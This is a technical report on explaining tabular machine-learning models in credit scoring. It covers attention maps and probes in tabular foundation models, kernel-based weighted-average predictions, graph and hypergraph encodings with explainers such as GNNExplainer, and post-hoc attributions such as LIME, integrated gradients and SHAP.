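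Kolberg and colleagues wanted importance scores for individual genes, so they switched off these steps and continued the model's pretraining without them. They then averaged the attention over all rows, heads and layers, though they acknowledge that it varies a lot between them. Many of the top genes matched earlier biological findings, which is encouraging for researchers looking for candidate genes. However, the attention maps describe the modified model, not the one most people use.

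TabICL identifies a column by the distribution of its values, and Qu and colleagues found that this fails when several columns have the same distribution. In their example, a dataset about a balance scale, all four features take the same five values equally often. Without a further safeguard, the model gave nearly identical vectors to rows that contained the same numbers in different columns, even when the scale tipped in opposite directions.

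To prevent this, TabICL encodes each column's position. Its predictions then depend on the arbitrary order of the columns, so by default it averages predictions over 32 runs with different column orders, class orders and scalings. Each run has its own attention maps, and an average of the maps doesn't explain the average of the predictions. A lender can avoid the averaging by using a single run, but its predictions then depend on one arbitrary column order. Biloš and colleagues found that reordering columns could change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

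This defect may be easy to repair. Biloš and colleagues removed the position information from TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2, and benchmark accuracy barely changed. After the edits, TabPFN v2's predictions no longer depended on the order of its feature groups, and TabICLv2's no longer changed when the columns were shifted circularly. Mitra, another foundation model, uses no position information and is about as accurate.

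Attention maps can still be right in easy cases. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, the maps and SHAP values ranked a table's two informative features in the same order, but most reasonable methods would have distinguished those features from random noise.

### Probing the layers

Researchers have also used probes to look for recognisable quantities inside these models. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal vectors at a given layer. If it succeeds, the quantity is decodable at that layer. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta and colleagues probed TabPFN v2 on synthetic tables with known formulas.

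Gupta and colleagues gave TabPFN many tables separately, each following z = αx + βy with its own α and β. They pooled the internal vectors and trained one probe to recover the coefficients, but it did poorly even on its training data. They then merged the tables into one large table, with an extra column indicating which pair of coefficients applied. A linear probe now recovered the coefficients well from about layer 6 onward, though less well at the last layer.

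The failed probe matters more to a model validator. If TabPFN encoded a feature's coefficient the same way for every table, a single decoder would let any lender read off the effect of debt ratio, as with a logistic regression. The experiment suggests that no common encoding exists. Gupta and colleagues add that even the successful probe may have learned to recognise which of the merged tables a row came from instead of decoding the coefficients.

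Another experiment used z = ab + c. A linear probe could recover the product ab in the middle layers, but less accurately in later layers. The answer z was decodable by about layer 5, but the model's output layer could not decode it correctly until about layer 7 or 8. Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN computes the product first and then adds c.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Decodability shows only that a simple model can extract the information. The probes could also recover c, and since ab = z − c, a linear probe could get the product by subtraction even if TabPFN had reached z without computing ab as a separate step. The timing is consistent with this, since the product did not become decodable earlier than the answer.

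Decodability also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe could probably recover income from the early layers of any network that takes income as an input, even if income had no effect on the predictions.

The layer at which an answer appears depends on the data and the probe. On 49 classification datasets, most of them real, Biloš and colleagues found that probes of TabPFN v2 did little better than chance until layer 9, where their accuracy jumped from 47% to 78%. For TabICLv2, they could classify rows with 82% accuracy after the first in-context layer, compared with 86% for the full model. Cai and colleagues, however, found that 84% of the movement in TabICLv2's predictions came in the last third of its layers. Biloš and colleagues fitted a new classifier at each layer, while Cai and colleagues applied the final layer's classifier throughout. The two findings are compatible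 because information can be present in early layers but not take its final form until later ones.

### Changing the computation

Interventions are stronger evidence than probes because they change what the model computes. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) disabled individual attention heads in TabPFN-2.5. Two first-layer heads concentrated their attention about equally on a few features, but only one of them affected the predictions much when disabled, so focused attention does not show that a head matters.

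That head had its largest effect in the first layer for z = ab + c, but near the end of the network for a task with 50 features. The researchers also tried to steer the model by adding a fixed direction to its internal vectors, a technique that works in language models. A direction derived from some rows barely improved predictions for others. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* covers only two synthetic datasets, but its results agree with the failed probe. TabPFN doesn't seem to have a fixed place where a validator could check how it treats debt ratio.

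Even a test that disables components can mislead if other components perform the same function. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six tabular models and found a lot of redundancy between layers. They built a version that applies a single layer repeatedly, which used 20% of the original's parameters and performed comparably.

Biloš and colleagues looked for simple rules that reproduce each model's predictions. For TabPFN v2, the rule is a vote at layer 9, in which each past row's label counts in proportion to the attention the row receives. The vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. Making the attention at that layer uniform reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%, so the model depends on how that attention is distributed.

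A good approximation of TabICLv2 is to average the final vectors of all past defaulters and of all repayers, then assign the applicant to the nearer average. This rule was 85.4% accurate, compared with 47.0% for a TabPFN-style vote on the same model. A lender using TabPFN v2 could therefore roughly identify a few influential past borrowers, while one using TabICLv2 could only say that the applicant was closer to the average defaulter.

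### Predictions as weighted averages

KernelICL turns the approximate vote into an exact one. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* replaces TabICL's final network with

ŷ(x) = Σ w_i y_i, where w_i = K(h(x), h(x_i)) / Σ_j K(h(x), h(x_j))

Here y_i is a past applicant's label, h is the embedding that the network produces, and K is a kernel, a simple function that measures how similar two embeddings are. Suppose that the lender has only four past applicants:

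| Past applicant | Weight | Label (1 = defaulted) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.6** |

The predicted probability of default is 60%, and two-thirds of it comes from A. If the lender found that A's record was a mistake and deleted it, the other weights would rise to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, and the prediction would fall to 33%. The prediction would probably change further, because the embeddings also depend on which past applicants are in the table.

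To measure how many records someone would have to inspect, the KernelICL paper uses perplexity:

PPL(w) = exp(−Σ w_i ln w_i)

For these weights it is about 3.6, so the prediction is spread about as widely as if 3.6 people had equal weight. Four equal weights would give 4, and a single weight of 1 would give 1.

The paper also grades models by how much structure their predictions have:

| Level | Requirement | Examples |
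|---|---|---|
| 0, opaque | None | TabICL |
| 1, mechanistic | The prediction is a weighted average of training labels | SoftKNN-ICL |
| 2, geometric | Past and new rows also share one embedding function | KernelICL with a dot-product kernel |
| 3, distance-based | The weights also depend only on distance | KernelICL with a Gaussian or nearest-neighbour kernel, ModernNCA |

Level 2 is harder to reach than it looks because TabICL adds labels to past applicants' vectors but not to new ones. If someone applied again with the same details, their two embeddings would differ. KernelICL avoids this by running the past applicants through the last stage a second time, as if they were new. Embedding can then take up to twice as long, but applicants with identical details are at distance zero.

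ModernNCA also reaches level 3, but by training its embedding on the lender's own table. This gives it parameters specific to that table, but means the lender cannot use a pretrained network.

### The cost of a readable vote

On 55 datasets with yes-or-no labels from the TALENT benchmark, the three KernelICL variants had average accuracies between 82.79% and 82.88%. TabICL scored 83.05% in a single run and 83.33% with its usual averaging. The paper found no significant difference between them, but it compared 14 methods at once, which makes small differences hard to detect. A TabICL that went through the same fine-tuning but kept an opaque final network is a more informative comparison. It scored 82.91%, so using the weighted average instead lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.12 percentage points.

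But most of those predictions are too diffuse for anyone to inspect. With the Gaussian kernel, the average perplexity was 28.6% of the number of training rows. For a lender with 10,000 past applicants, that is about 2,900 people. The nearest-neighbour kernel lowered it to 11.9%, or about 1,200 people. Limiting the vote to five neighbours made it easy to read, but accuracy fell to 81.28%, about 1.8 points below a single run of TabICL. That gap is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost here by making the explanation readable.

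TabPFN-3 has since adopted a similar final step for classification. It averages the training labels, weighted by attention, and then averages the results over several heads. Prior Labs introduced this step so the model could handle many classes, but it also means one of the stronger foundation models would qualify for level 1. A lender that wanted to use the weights would still have to combine them across the runs that TabPFN-3 averages and account for any recalibration afterwards.

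### Similar in what way?

KernelICL's weights are exact, but the network that determines them is as opaque as before. If an applicant learns that they resemble A and asks how, the only exact answer is that two lists of 512 numbers are close together. Like Eisenberg and colleagues' hybrid, KernelICL is not transparent, because its readable last step follows a long hidden calculation.

The weights also understate how much other people affect the prediction. In the five-neighbour version, only five labels enter the average, but the whole table influences the embeddings that determine who those five neighbours are. Deleting someone with a weight of zero could therefore still change the prediction.

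The lender can at least check which features the neighbours have in common. The KernelICL paper does this for a diabetes dataset, using five neighbours for each of 154 test patients. Compared with ordinary nearest neighbours, KernelICL's neighbours were more alike in glucose and body mass index, which are well-known risk factors, and less alike in insulin and skin thickness. KernelICL also classified ten more patients correctly. These similarities are averages over patients, so the neighbours of any one patient could be similar for other reasons. A list of neighbours also doesn't show how much each feature contributed, so a lender that has to give reasons for a refusal would still need a post-hoc attribution.

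Using past records at prediction time also creates a privacy problem. A lender can delete its training data after fitting a scorecard, but a model with row attention needs the records, or vectors computed from them, for as long as it is in use. If the lender uses a hosted version, such as the one Prior Labs offers, it also has to send its customers' records to another company, though Prior Labs sells licences for running the model in-house.

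Showing applicants the similar cases is riskier still. In a small town, an income of $41,500, two missed payments and a default might identify a neighbour. A hospital with few cases of a rare disease faces the same problem. The lender could round the values, or say only that 30 of the 50 most similar borrowers defaulted. Either would better protect past customers, but the applicant could no longer judge whether those borrowers were like them.

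## Graph and hypergraph encodings

For each prediction, a model with row attention calculates how much to draw on every past record. A graph network passes information only along links between particular items. A validator can list these links, which seems to make the model easier to explain, but a link shows only that information could pass between two items. The validator still has to find out how that information affected the score.

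### Turning a table into a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges, each of which joins two nodes. A table has neither, so the model's designer must choose what the nodes represent. In a feature graph, each node is a column, so the example applicant has four nodes, and an edge between debt ratio and missed payments is meant to represent their interaction. In an instance graph, each node is a whole row, so the applicant is one node among thousands, with edges to similar or related applicants. In a hypergraph, an edge can join more than two nodes, so a single hyperedge can join all the cells of a row.

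Li, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Data Learning*, survey the reasons for representing tables as graphs. A feature graph can learn combinations of features that an analyst would otherwise have to list by hand, such as being female, over 20 and a lawyer. An instance graph can use the fact that patients with similar symptoms often have similar diseases. It can also include unlabeled rows as nodes, which helps a hospital that has many records but few confirmed diagnoses.

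Each encoding makes something different hard to see:

| Encoding | Nodes | Edges | Hard to see in a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature graph | Columns | Pairs of columns | Whether an edge reflects the data or only the training |
| Instance graph | Rows | Pairs of similar or related rows | Which people influenced the score |
| Hypergraph | Cells | Whole rows, whole columns or the table | How a hyperedge's effect divides among its members |

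### Two rounds of messages

Graph networks work in rounds. Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-Based Tabular Deep Learning*, write one round as

h_i^(l) = φ(h_i^(l−1), ⊕_{j∈N(i)} ψ(h_i^(l−1), h_j^(l−1), A_ij))

Here h_i^(l) is the vector of node i after round l, N(i) is the set of its neighbours, and A_ij is the weight of the edge between i and j. The function ψ computes a message from each neighbour, ⊕ combines the messages, for example by adding or averaging them, and φ merges the result with the node's own vector. The network learns ψ and φ in training.

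For a simple instance graph, suppose that each applicant has a single number, missed payments, and that every round replaces it with half of itself plus half of the neighbours' average. The example applicant has links to two past applicants, P and Q, and P also has a link to R:

| Applicant | Neighbours | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example applicant | P, Q | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
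| P | Example applicant, R | 0 | 2 | 2.125 |
| Q | Example applicant | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| R | P | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |

In the first round, the example applicant receives information only from P and Q, and the applicant's value becomes ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. R's six missed payments also help to raise P from 0 to 2 in that round. Part of this increase reaches the applicant through P in the second round, and the applicant ends at 1.75. If R had missed no payments, the applicant would have ended at 1.375, even though R and the applicant are not directly linked.

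This toy network is linear, so we can trace the result exactly. The applicant's own record has a weight of 7/16, P and Q have 1/4 each, and R has 1/16. Part of the applicant's 7/16 comes from its own values passing to P and Q and back. A real network applies nonlinear functions between rounds, so the weights are no longer fixed. R's influence then depends on the values of P and the other nearby records.

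The number of people who can affect a score also grows quickly with each round. If each row draws on its ten nearest neighbours, a prediction can use 10 rows in the first round and up to 100 more in the second. The total is usually smaller because similar applicants share neighbours, but a loan officer who looks only at the applicant's ten direct links could still miss most of the people who affected the score.

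### Recorded and computed links

The edges of an instance graph can come from records, such as joint accounts, shared addresses or payments between businesses, which add information that the columns don't contain. A lender with only a table of applicants has to compute the edges from the columns, for example by linking each applicant to the ten most similar ones, so the edges add no new information. These edges also depend on choices that have little to do with credit. If the lender measures income in dollars and leaves the debt ratio as a fraction, income will decide almost every link.

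Whether a link was recorded or computed affects what a loan applicant can challenge. Someone refused partly because of a shared address can show that the address is out of date. If a formula linked the applicant to a stranger, the applicant could dispute the formula but would have no fact to correct. Both kinds of link may be entered as a 1 in the network's input matrix, so the lender has to keep a separate record of where each link came from. Recorded links also need a further check, because a shared address can be a proxy for race.

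Computed links can also change without the applicant doing anything. When the lender adds last month's borrowers and recomputes the links, the applicant may get ten different neighbours and a different score.

### Hyperedges in HyTrel

*HYTREL* (Chen, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) represents a table as a hypergraph. Each cell is a node that belongs to three hyperedges, one each for its row, its column and the whole table. A table with 10,000 applicants and four features has 40,000 nodes and 10,005 hyperedges.

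Each of HyTrel's 12 layers first computes an attention-weighted average of the cells in each hyperedge. A small network merges that average with the hyperedge's previous vector. The layer then updates each cell from a weighted average of its three hyperedges. Because every cell belongs to the table hyperedge, one applicant's debt ratio can affect any other applicant's cells within a single layer. In the instance graph with ten neighbours, distant applicants can affect each other only after several rounds, if at all.

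Suppose a model built this way refuses the example applicant mainly because of the row hyperedge. That hyperedge covers all four features, so the applicant still doesn't know which one mattered. As with FT-Transformer, the attention weights don't show which one did. From the second layer on, each cell's vector also includes information from its column and from the whole table, so part of the row's effect may come from other people's data. Dividing the effect among the four cells requires a rule from outside the model, such as Shapley values.

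HyTrel avoids one problem of tabular foundation models, which is that their predictions can depend on column order. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, HyTrel gives two tables the same representation exactly when one is a reordering of the other's rows and columns. It therefore doesn't need to average over column orders the way TabICL does.

It is unknown whether HyTrel would predict defaults well, because Chen and colleagues did not test it on predicting a label for a row. They pretrained it on 27 million tables from Wikipedia and the web, each cut to at most 30 rows and 20 columns, and the model reads each cell as text. HyTrel beat the other models they tried at identifying what a column contains, how two columns relate, what type a table is, and whether two tables are similar.

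### Feature graphs with a known answer

Feature graphs are closer to the lender's problem because their designers built them for prediction and often present the learned edges as an explanation. FiGNN, a click-prediction model, learns a weight for each pair of input features. T2G-Former is a modified transformer that learns a graph of relations between features, and INCE does something similar with a different kind of network. The developers typically published a picture of the edges for one or two real datasets and argued that the linked features were related in meaning. Such pictures show only that the edges are plausible, because most people would find an edge between income and debt ratio sensible whether or not it was correct.

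Dubbeldam and colleagues point out that training rewards these models only for accurate predictions, not for correct graphs. To check the edges, they generated data from known graphs. Each dataset had ten variables, and they chose one at random as the target. For three Gaussian datasets, they drew a random graph, then a covariance matrix consistent with it, and then normally distributed rows. For three causal datasets, they computed each variable from its parents with nonlinear formulas such as (x₁x₂ + x₁²)/2 and added noise.

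A missing edge means that two variables are independent once all the others are known. For example, if income affects default only through the debt ratio, knowing income doesn't help predict default once the lender knows the debt ratio, so the graph has no edge between income and default. For the causal data, Dubbeldam and colleagues also had to link variables that jointly determine a third, because knowing the third makes the other two dependent.

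They trained the three graph models and FT-Transformer, whose attention between columns they treat as an implicit graph. After tuning, they averaged the attention weights over test rows, heads and layers, ignored each feature's attention to itself, and rescaled the rest. (INCE has its own formula for edge strength.) The AUROC here is the probability that a true edge has a higher weight than a pair with no edge. With 4,000 training rows, the results were:

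| Dataset | FT-Transformer | FiGNN | INCE | T2G-Former | BDgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Causal 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Causal 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Causal 3 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The four networks average 0.51, which is about chance. BDgraph, a statistical method designed to recover such graphs, is nearly perfect on the Gaussian data and usually better than the networks on the causal data. More data didn't help the networks when Dubbeldam and colleagues used up to 100,000 training rows, although they tested this on only two of the six datasets and with default settings.

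Results on individual datasets differed from the averages. On the first causal dataset, FT-Transformer's edges were better than BDgraph's. On the second, FT-Transformer scored 0.37, which means it tended to give true edges lower weights than false ones. A lender with real data cannot tell which case applies.

The comparison favours BDgraph in two ways. BDgraph assumes Gaussian data, so its near-perfect scores on such data are expected. FiGNN also has no node for the target, so Dubbeldam and colleagues set the target's edges to zero, which guaranteed that FiGNN would miss any true edges to the target.

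### Imposing the true graph

Dubbeldam and colleagues then retrained each network with every false edge blocked. The first causal dataset showed the largest gains. The table gives R², the share of the target's variance that the model predicts:

| Model | 1,000 rows, all edges | 1,000 rows, true edges | 4,000 rows, all edges | 4,000 rows, true edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
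| FiGNN | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.713 |
| INCE | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| T2G-Former | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.722 |

With 1,000 rows, INCE and T2G-Former improve a lot. With 4,000, they have mostly learned to ignore the false edges, and the gain shrinks. On the other five datasets, every model gained less than 0.04 with 1,000 rows. FiGNN hardly benefits, probably because it pools all the features for prediction instead of using a target node. When Dubbeldam and colleagues changed T2G-Former to pool features in the same way, it also benefited less.

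A lender can't impose the true graph, because nobody knows it. It could estimate one with a method like BDgraph, but if the method missed an edge, the network could no longer learn that influence directly. Using a different model might also be simpler, since TabPFN reached 0.720 on this dataset with 1,000 rows and no graph.

The experiment also shows that finding the graph and predicting the target are different tasks. BDgraph can represent only linear relationships, so its R² on the first causal dataset was just 0.29. The networks predicted far better, even though their edges were often wrong.

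### Dependence and interaction

Dubbeldam and colleagues argue that learned edges should not be used as explanations. Their graphs are small, with no categorical features and few other complications of real tables, but models that fail on ten variables are unlikely to do better on a hundred. Averaging attention across heads is a more serious limitation, because if one of eight heads followed the true edges, the other seven could hide it. They acknowledge this but see no strong evidence that combining the heads differently would change the result.

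The hardest question is whether dependence in the data is the right standard. Suppose that a target is the sum of an effect of income, an effect of account age and some noise, and that the two features are unrelated. Among people with the same target value, those with higher incomes will tend to have newer accounts, because the two effects must add up to roughly the same total. The true graph therefore links income and account age. But their effects on the target only add, so they do not interact in the sense of the 9 leftover percentage points in the earlier loan example.

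In all the Gaussian datasets, the best prediction is a weighted sum of the target's neighbours, which a network can compute without any edge between two inputs. But the AUROC is calculated over all 45 possible edges, and 36 of those are between inputs, so a network could score 0.5 and still use the right features in the right way.

The experiment shows that the edges are a poor guide to the data, but it doesn't show whether they describe the model. This is consistent with Gorishniy and colleagues' finding that average attention ranks single columns fairly well, since that ranking doesn't measure relationships between pairs. A bank that wants to tell its regulator that debt ratio and missed payments are linked among its borrowers should not cite T2G-Former's edges. To say that the model combines them, the bank has to change the edges in the trained model and check how its predictions respond.

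### GNNExplainer

The best-known method for explaining a prediction from a graph model is GNNExplainer (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which was designed to work with any graph network. It looks for a small set of edges that is enough to reproduce one prediction. These edges connect people in an instance graph and columns in a feature graph.

The method gives each edge an adjustable number, which a function σ squeezes to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the edge by the result. It then uses gradient descent to minimise

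−log P(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + penalties

where ŷ is the class the network originally predicted, A holds the edges, M the adjustable numbers and X the features, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first term is small when the weakened graph still gives the original prediction. The penalties favour using few edges and push each number towards 0 or 1. Finally, GNNExplainer drops the edges with low values. If the links to P and Q end near 0.9 and the rest near 0.1, P and Q are nearly enough to reproduce the refusal.

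A second mask does the same for features. GNNExplainer replaces masked values with random draws from the data. Setting them to zero would be wrong for a feature such as missed payments, where zero means a clean record rather than a missing value.

This output lacks several things that someone who has to give reasons would need. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the masks don't show whether a feature or an edge raised or lowered the prediction. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) observes that the feature mask applies to a whole feature, not to particular nodes. If it highlights missed payments, the lender can't tell whether the applicant's own missed payments mattered or those of P and Q, so an applicant with a clean record could be told that missed payments led to the refusal.

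The same paper describes GNNExplainer's objective as capturing sufficiency, meaning that the selected part alone gives the prediction. It doesn't ensure necessity, meaning that the prediction would change without that part. Suppose that P and Q both defaulted and that a link to either would be enough for a refusal. GNNExplainer could select only P, but the applicant would still be refused without P. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines the faithfulness of a graph explanation as the harmonic mean of the two:

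2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity)

An explanation with a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0 scores 0. The paper proves that explanations that pick out a minimal subgraph get this score on some tasks, because a faithful explanation has to include every cause.

### How well the explainers do

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs with planted patterns. In one, they attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph and labelled every node by its position in a house. They counted the edges of the house as the correct explanation. Across four such datasets, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than gradients or attention weights. But they set each explanation to the size of the true pattern, which a lender wouldn't know.

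The correct explanation is also uncertain, because a square or a triangle from the house is usually enough to produce the right prediction (*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, 2021). A network might therefore use only the triangle, and an explainer that correctly identified this would get a lower score.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, built a generator of artificial graphs to avoid such problems. They measured the overlap between the edges an explanation method selected and the true edges, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. If each set has six edges and they share two, the overlap is 2/10. GNNExplainer scored 0.152 for edges, hardly better than the 0.135 for a random choice, and 0.102 for nodes, below the 0.148 for a random choice. SubgraphX, which searches for valuable subgraphs, did best,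 with 0.271 for edges and 0.324 for nodes.

In an earlier comparison, *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) tested explanations on a graph of credit defaults. They kept the top 25% of edges or features from each explanation, slightly altered the applicant's data and links, and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the full graph. The average change was 0.021 for GNNExplainer and 0.020 for random edges. Changes this small might mean only that the edges hardly mattered on that graph, but GNNExplainer also did no better than chance on a citation network where removing edges changed the predictions a lot (0.430 versus 0.431 for random edges).

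The most recent evidence is more favourable to simple methods. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explainers on ten tasks, producing about two million explanations. They removed edges in the order each explainer gave and scored it by how often the model's output fell faster than with a random order, so 0.5 is roughly chance. GNNExplainer scored 0.48 to 0.60 for edges, depending on the type of task, and 0.60 to 0.90 for features. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, scored at least 0.83 for edges and 0.78 for features. Ties count as failures, so a score just below 0.5 doesn't prove that an explainer is worse than random.

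These results conflict with those from 2021, when gradient methods did poorly. GraphMask, which learns to identify the edges a network doesn't need, was the best method on the credit graph then, but Nerini and colleagues advise against using it. One likely reason for the conflict is that the 2021 study kept the parts an explainer selected, while Nerini and colleagues removed them. Keeping them tests sufficiency and removing them is closer to testing necessity, so an explainer can do well on one test and badly on the other. The datasets also differ, and none in the newer study concerns credit. A lender would need to run both tests on its own graph. Nerini and colleagues suggest testing an explainer on 50 to 100 predictions for a first look and on at least 200 before relying on it in production.

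GNNExplainer gives slightly different masks each time it runs, so the same refusal could come with different reasons on different runs. Input×Gradient always gives the same explanation and takes about 0.03 seconds or less, compared with one to three seconds for GNNExplainer.

Several members of Nerini's team work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and their software can turn scores into sentences. Their example for a refused loan gives a high debt-to-income ratio as the reason and adds that the model used connections to three accounts with earlier defaults. An applicant who read this would probably ask whose accounts they were, and answering would raise the same privacy problem as showing applicants similar past borrowers.

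## Computing feature attributions after training

Attention weights, similar past applicants and graph edges can show where a network's information came from, but none of them gives the debt ratio's contribution to one applicant's score. Post-hoc attribution methods estimate that contribution by running the trained model on altered inputs or by measuring how sensitive its output is to each input. Most of them work with any model, so a lender can use the same software for an FT-Transformer, a graph network or TabPFN. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that all of these methods rely on assumptions. For example, the user has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent and whom to compare the applicant with. Two analysts who decide differently can give the same applicant different reasons, even if both calculate correctly.

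### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance, which Gorishniy and colleagues used to check their attention rankings, works with any model. The lender computes the AUROC on its test applicants, shuffles the missed-payment values among them while leaving the other columns unchanged, then scores the applicants again and recomputes the AUROC. If the AUROC falls from 0.788 to 0.741, missed payments have an importance of 0.047. Because the shuffle is random, the lender repeats it several times and averages the results.

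Permutation importance can make columns with overlapping information look unimportant. If a model relies equally on missed payments and on accounts in arrears, shuffling one column leaves the other intact, and the AUROC may hardly change.

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) deletes a feature's column and retrains the model. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024), it roughly indicates whether the feature has information that no other feature has. Retraining a transformer for every column usually takes too much compute, but TabPFN has no separate training step, so the lender only has to delete the column from its records and run the model again.

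LOCO and permutation importance can disagree. Suppose a model uses missed payments and ignores arrears, although arrears would have predicted just as well. Missed payments then have high permutation importance because the model relies on them, but their LOCO score is about zero because a model retrained without them would use arrears instead.

### A straight line around one applicant

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a linear model to the opaque model's behavior nearby. Konstantinov and Utkin (2021), in *Attention-like feature explanation for tabular data*, describe the basic procedure, which is to generate many points around the applicant's row and see how the predictions change. LIME then chooses the coefficients that minimise

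Σ π(z) (f(z) − b₀ − Σ b_j z_j)²

where the first sum runs over the generated rows z, f is the opaque model, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for rows closer to the applicant's. The coefficients b_j are the explanation.

The user has to decide how close the generated rows should be to the applicant's row. Suppose a model's score is 4 for debt ratios above 40% and 0 otherwise, and the applicant's debt ratio is 45%. If LIME generates debt ratios between 43% and 47%, every row scores 4, the fitted line is flat, and the debt ratio appears not to matter. If it generates them between 25% and 65%, the line slopes upward. Both lines describe the model correctly over their own range, but only the second would help this applicant, by showing that the debt ratio affects the score.

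### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, as most neural networks' outputs do. The user picks a reference row x′, and the method adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the reference to the applicant:

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

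Changing the reference can change the explanation even if the reference score stays the same. Suppose part of a network's log-odds is 0.01 × debt ratio in percent × missed payments, which for the example applicant is 0.01 × 45 × 2 = 0.9. With a reference of zero for both features, each feature gets 0.45. With a reference of a 20% debt ratio and no missed payments, the term is still zero at the reference, but the debt ratio now gets 0.25 and missed payments get 0.65. Sarpong and Commey note that many implementations use zeros as the reference. Zero means an average applicant in a standardised column, but an applicant with no debts in a raw column of debt ratios.

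The method doesn't suit gradient-boosted trees, because their output is constant between splits and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Categorical features are also a problem, because the line from "renting" to "owning" passes through values that no real person could have.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a prediction, the members are the features. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when the lender knows only the features in the set S. With d features, feature j gets

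φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. The second bracket is what j adds once the features in S are known, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before j.

The loan model from the start of the report gave a 4% risk of default for a debt ratio of 20% with no missed payments, and 24% for the example applicant. If we reveal the applicant's debt ratio first, it adds 3 percentage points and missed payments then add 17. In the other order, missed payments add 8 points and the debt ratio then adds 12. Averaged over the two orders, the debt ratio adds 7.5 points and missed payments add 12.5, which together equal the 20-point difference between the two predictions.

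*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) lists four properties that justify the formula. The contributions add up to the total, features that always have the same effect get equal shares, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the values for a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' values. Shapley proved that no other formula has all four. The proof takes v as given, so it doesn't help a lender choose v.

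A feature's Shapley value can also differ from the effect of changing that feature. The Shapley value for missed payments is 12.5 points, but without them this applicant's risk would fall by 17. Consider a second model with no interactions, which starts at 4% and adds 7.5 points for the high debt ratio and 12.5 for the missed payments. It gives the applicant the same 24% risk and the same Shapley values. But if the applicant cut their debt ratio to 20%, their risk would be 12% under the first model and 16.5% under the second. With a cut-off of 15%, the applicant would then qualify for the loan only under the first model.

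### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Four features have only 16 subsets, but 20 features have more than a million. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for approximating Shapley values, of which KernelSHAP works with any model. KernelSHAP draws a sample of subsets. For each one, it keeps the applicant's values for the features in the subset, fills in the others from background rows, and averages the model's outputs to estimate v(S). It then fits a linear model that predicts v(S) from which features were present, weighting each subset by

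w(S) = (d − 1)/[C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. With four features, subsets of one or three get a weight of 0.25 and subsets of two get 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so in practice the software forces the contributions to add up to the prediction. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) identifies this property as a difference from the original LIME. With every subset included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values for the chosen v.

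The user chooses how many feature subsets to sample and how many background rows to use for filling in the features missing from each subset. With 2,000 subsets and 100 rows, explaining one applicant takes 200,000 predictions. Using fewer subsets or rows makes the values noisier, so the same applicant can get different contributions on different runs.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes TreeSHAP as the extension of SHAP for models made of decision trees. TreeSHAP avoids sampling subsets of features. A tree six levels deep tests at most six features on any path, so the algorithm can account for all the subsets while working through the tree, without listing them. It then adds up the results over the trees. Users still choose how to treat absent features. The software can fill them in from background rows, or follow both branches at a split and weight each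 by the share of training rows that took it.

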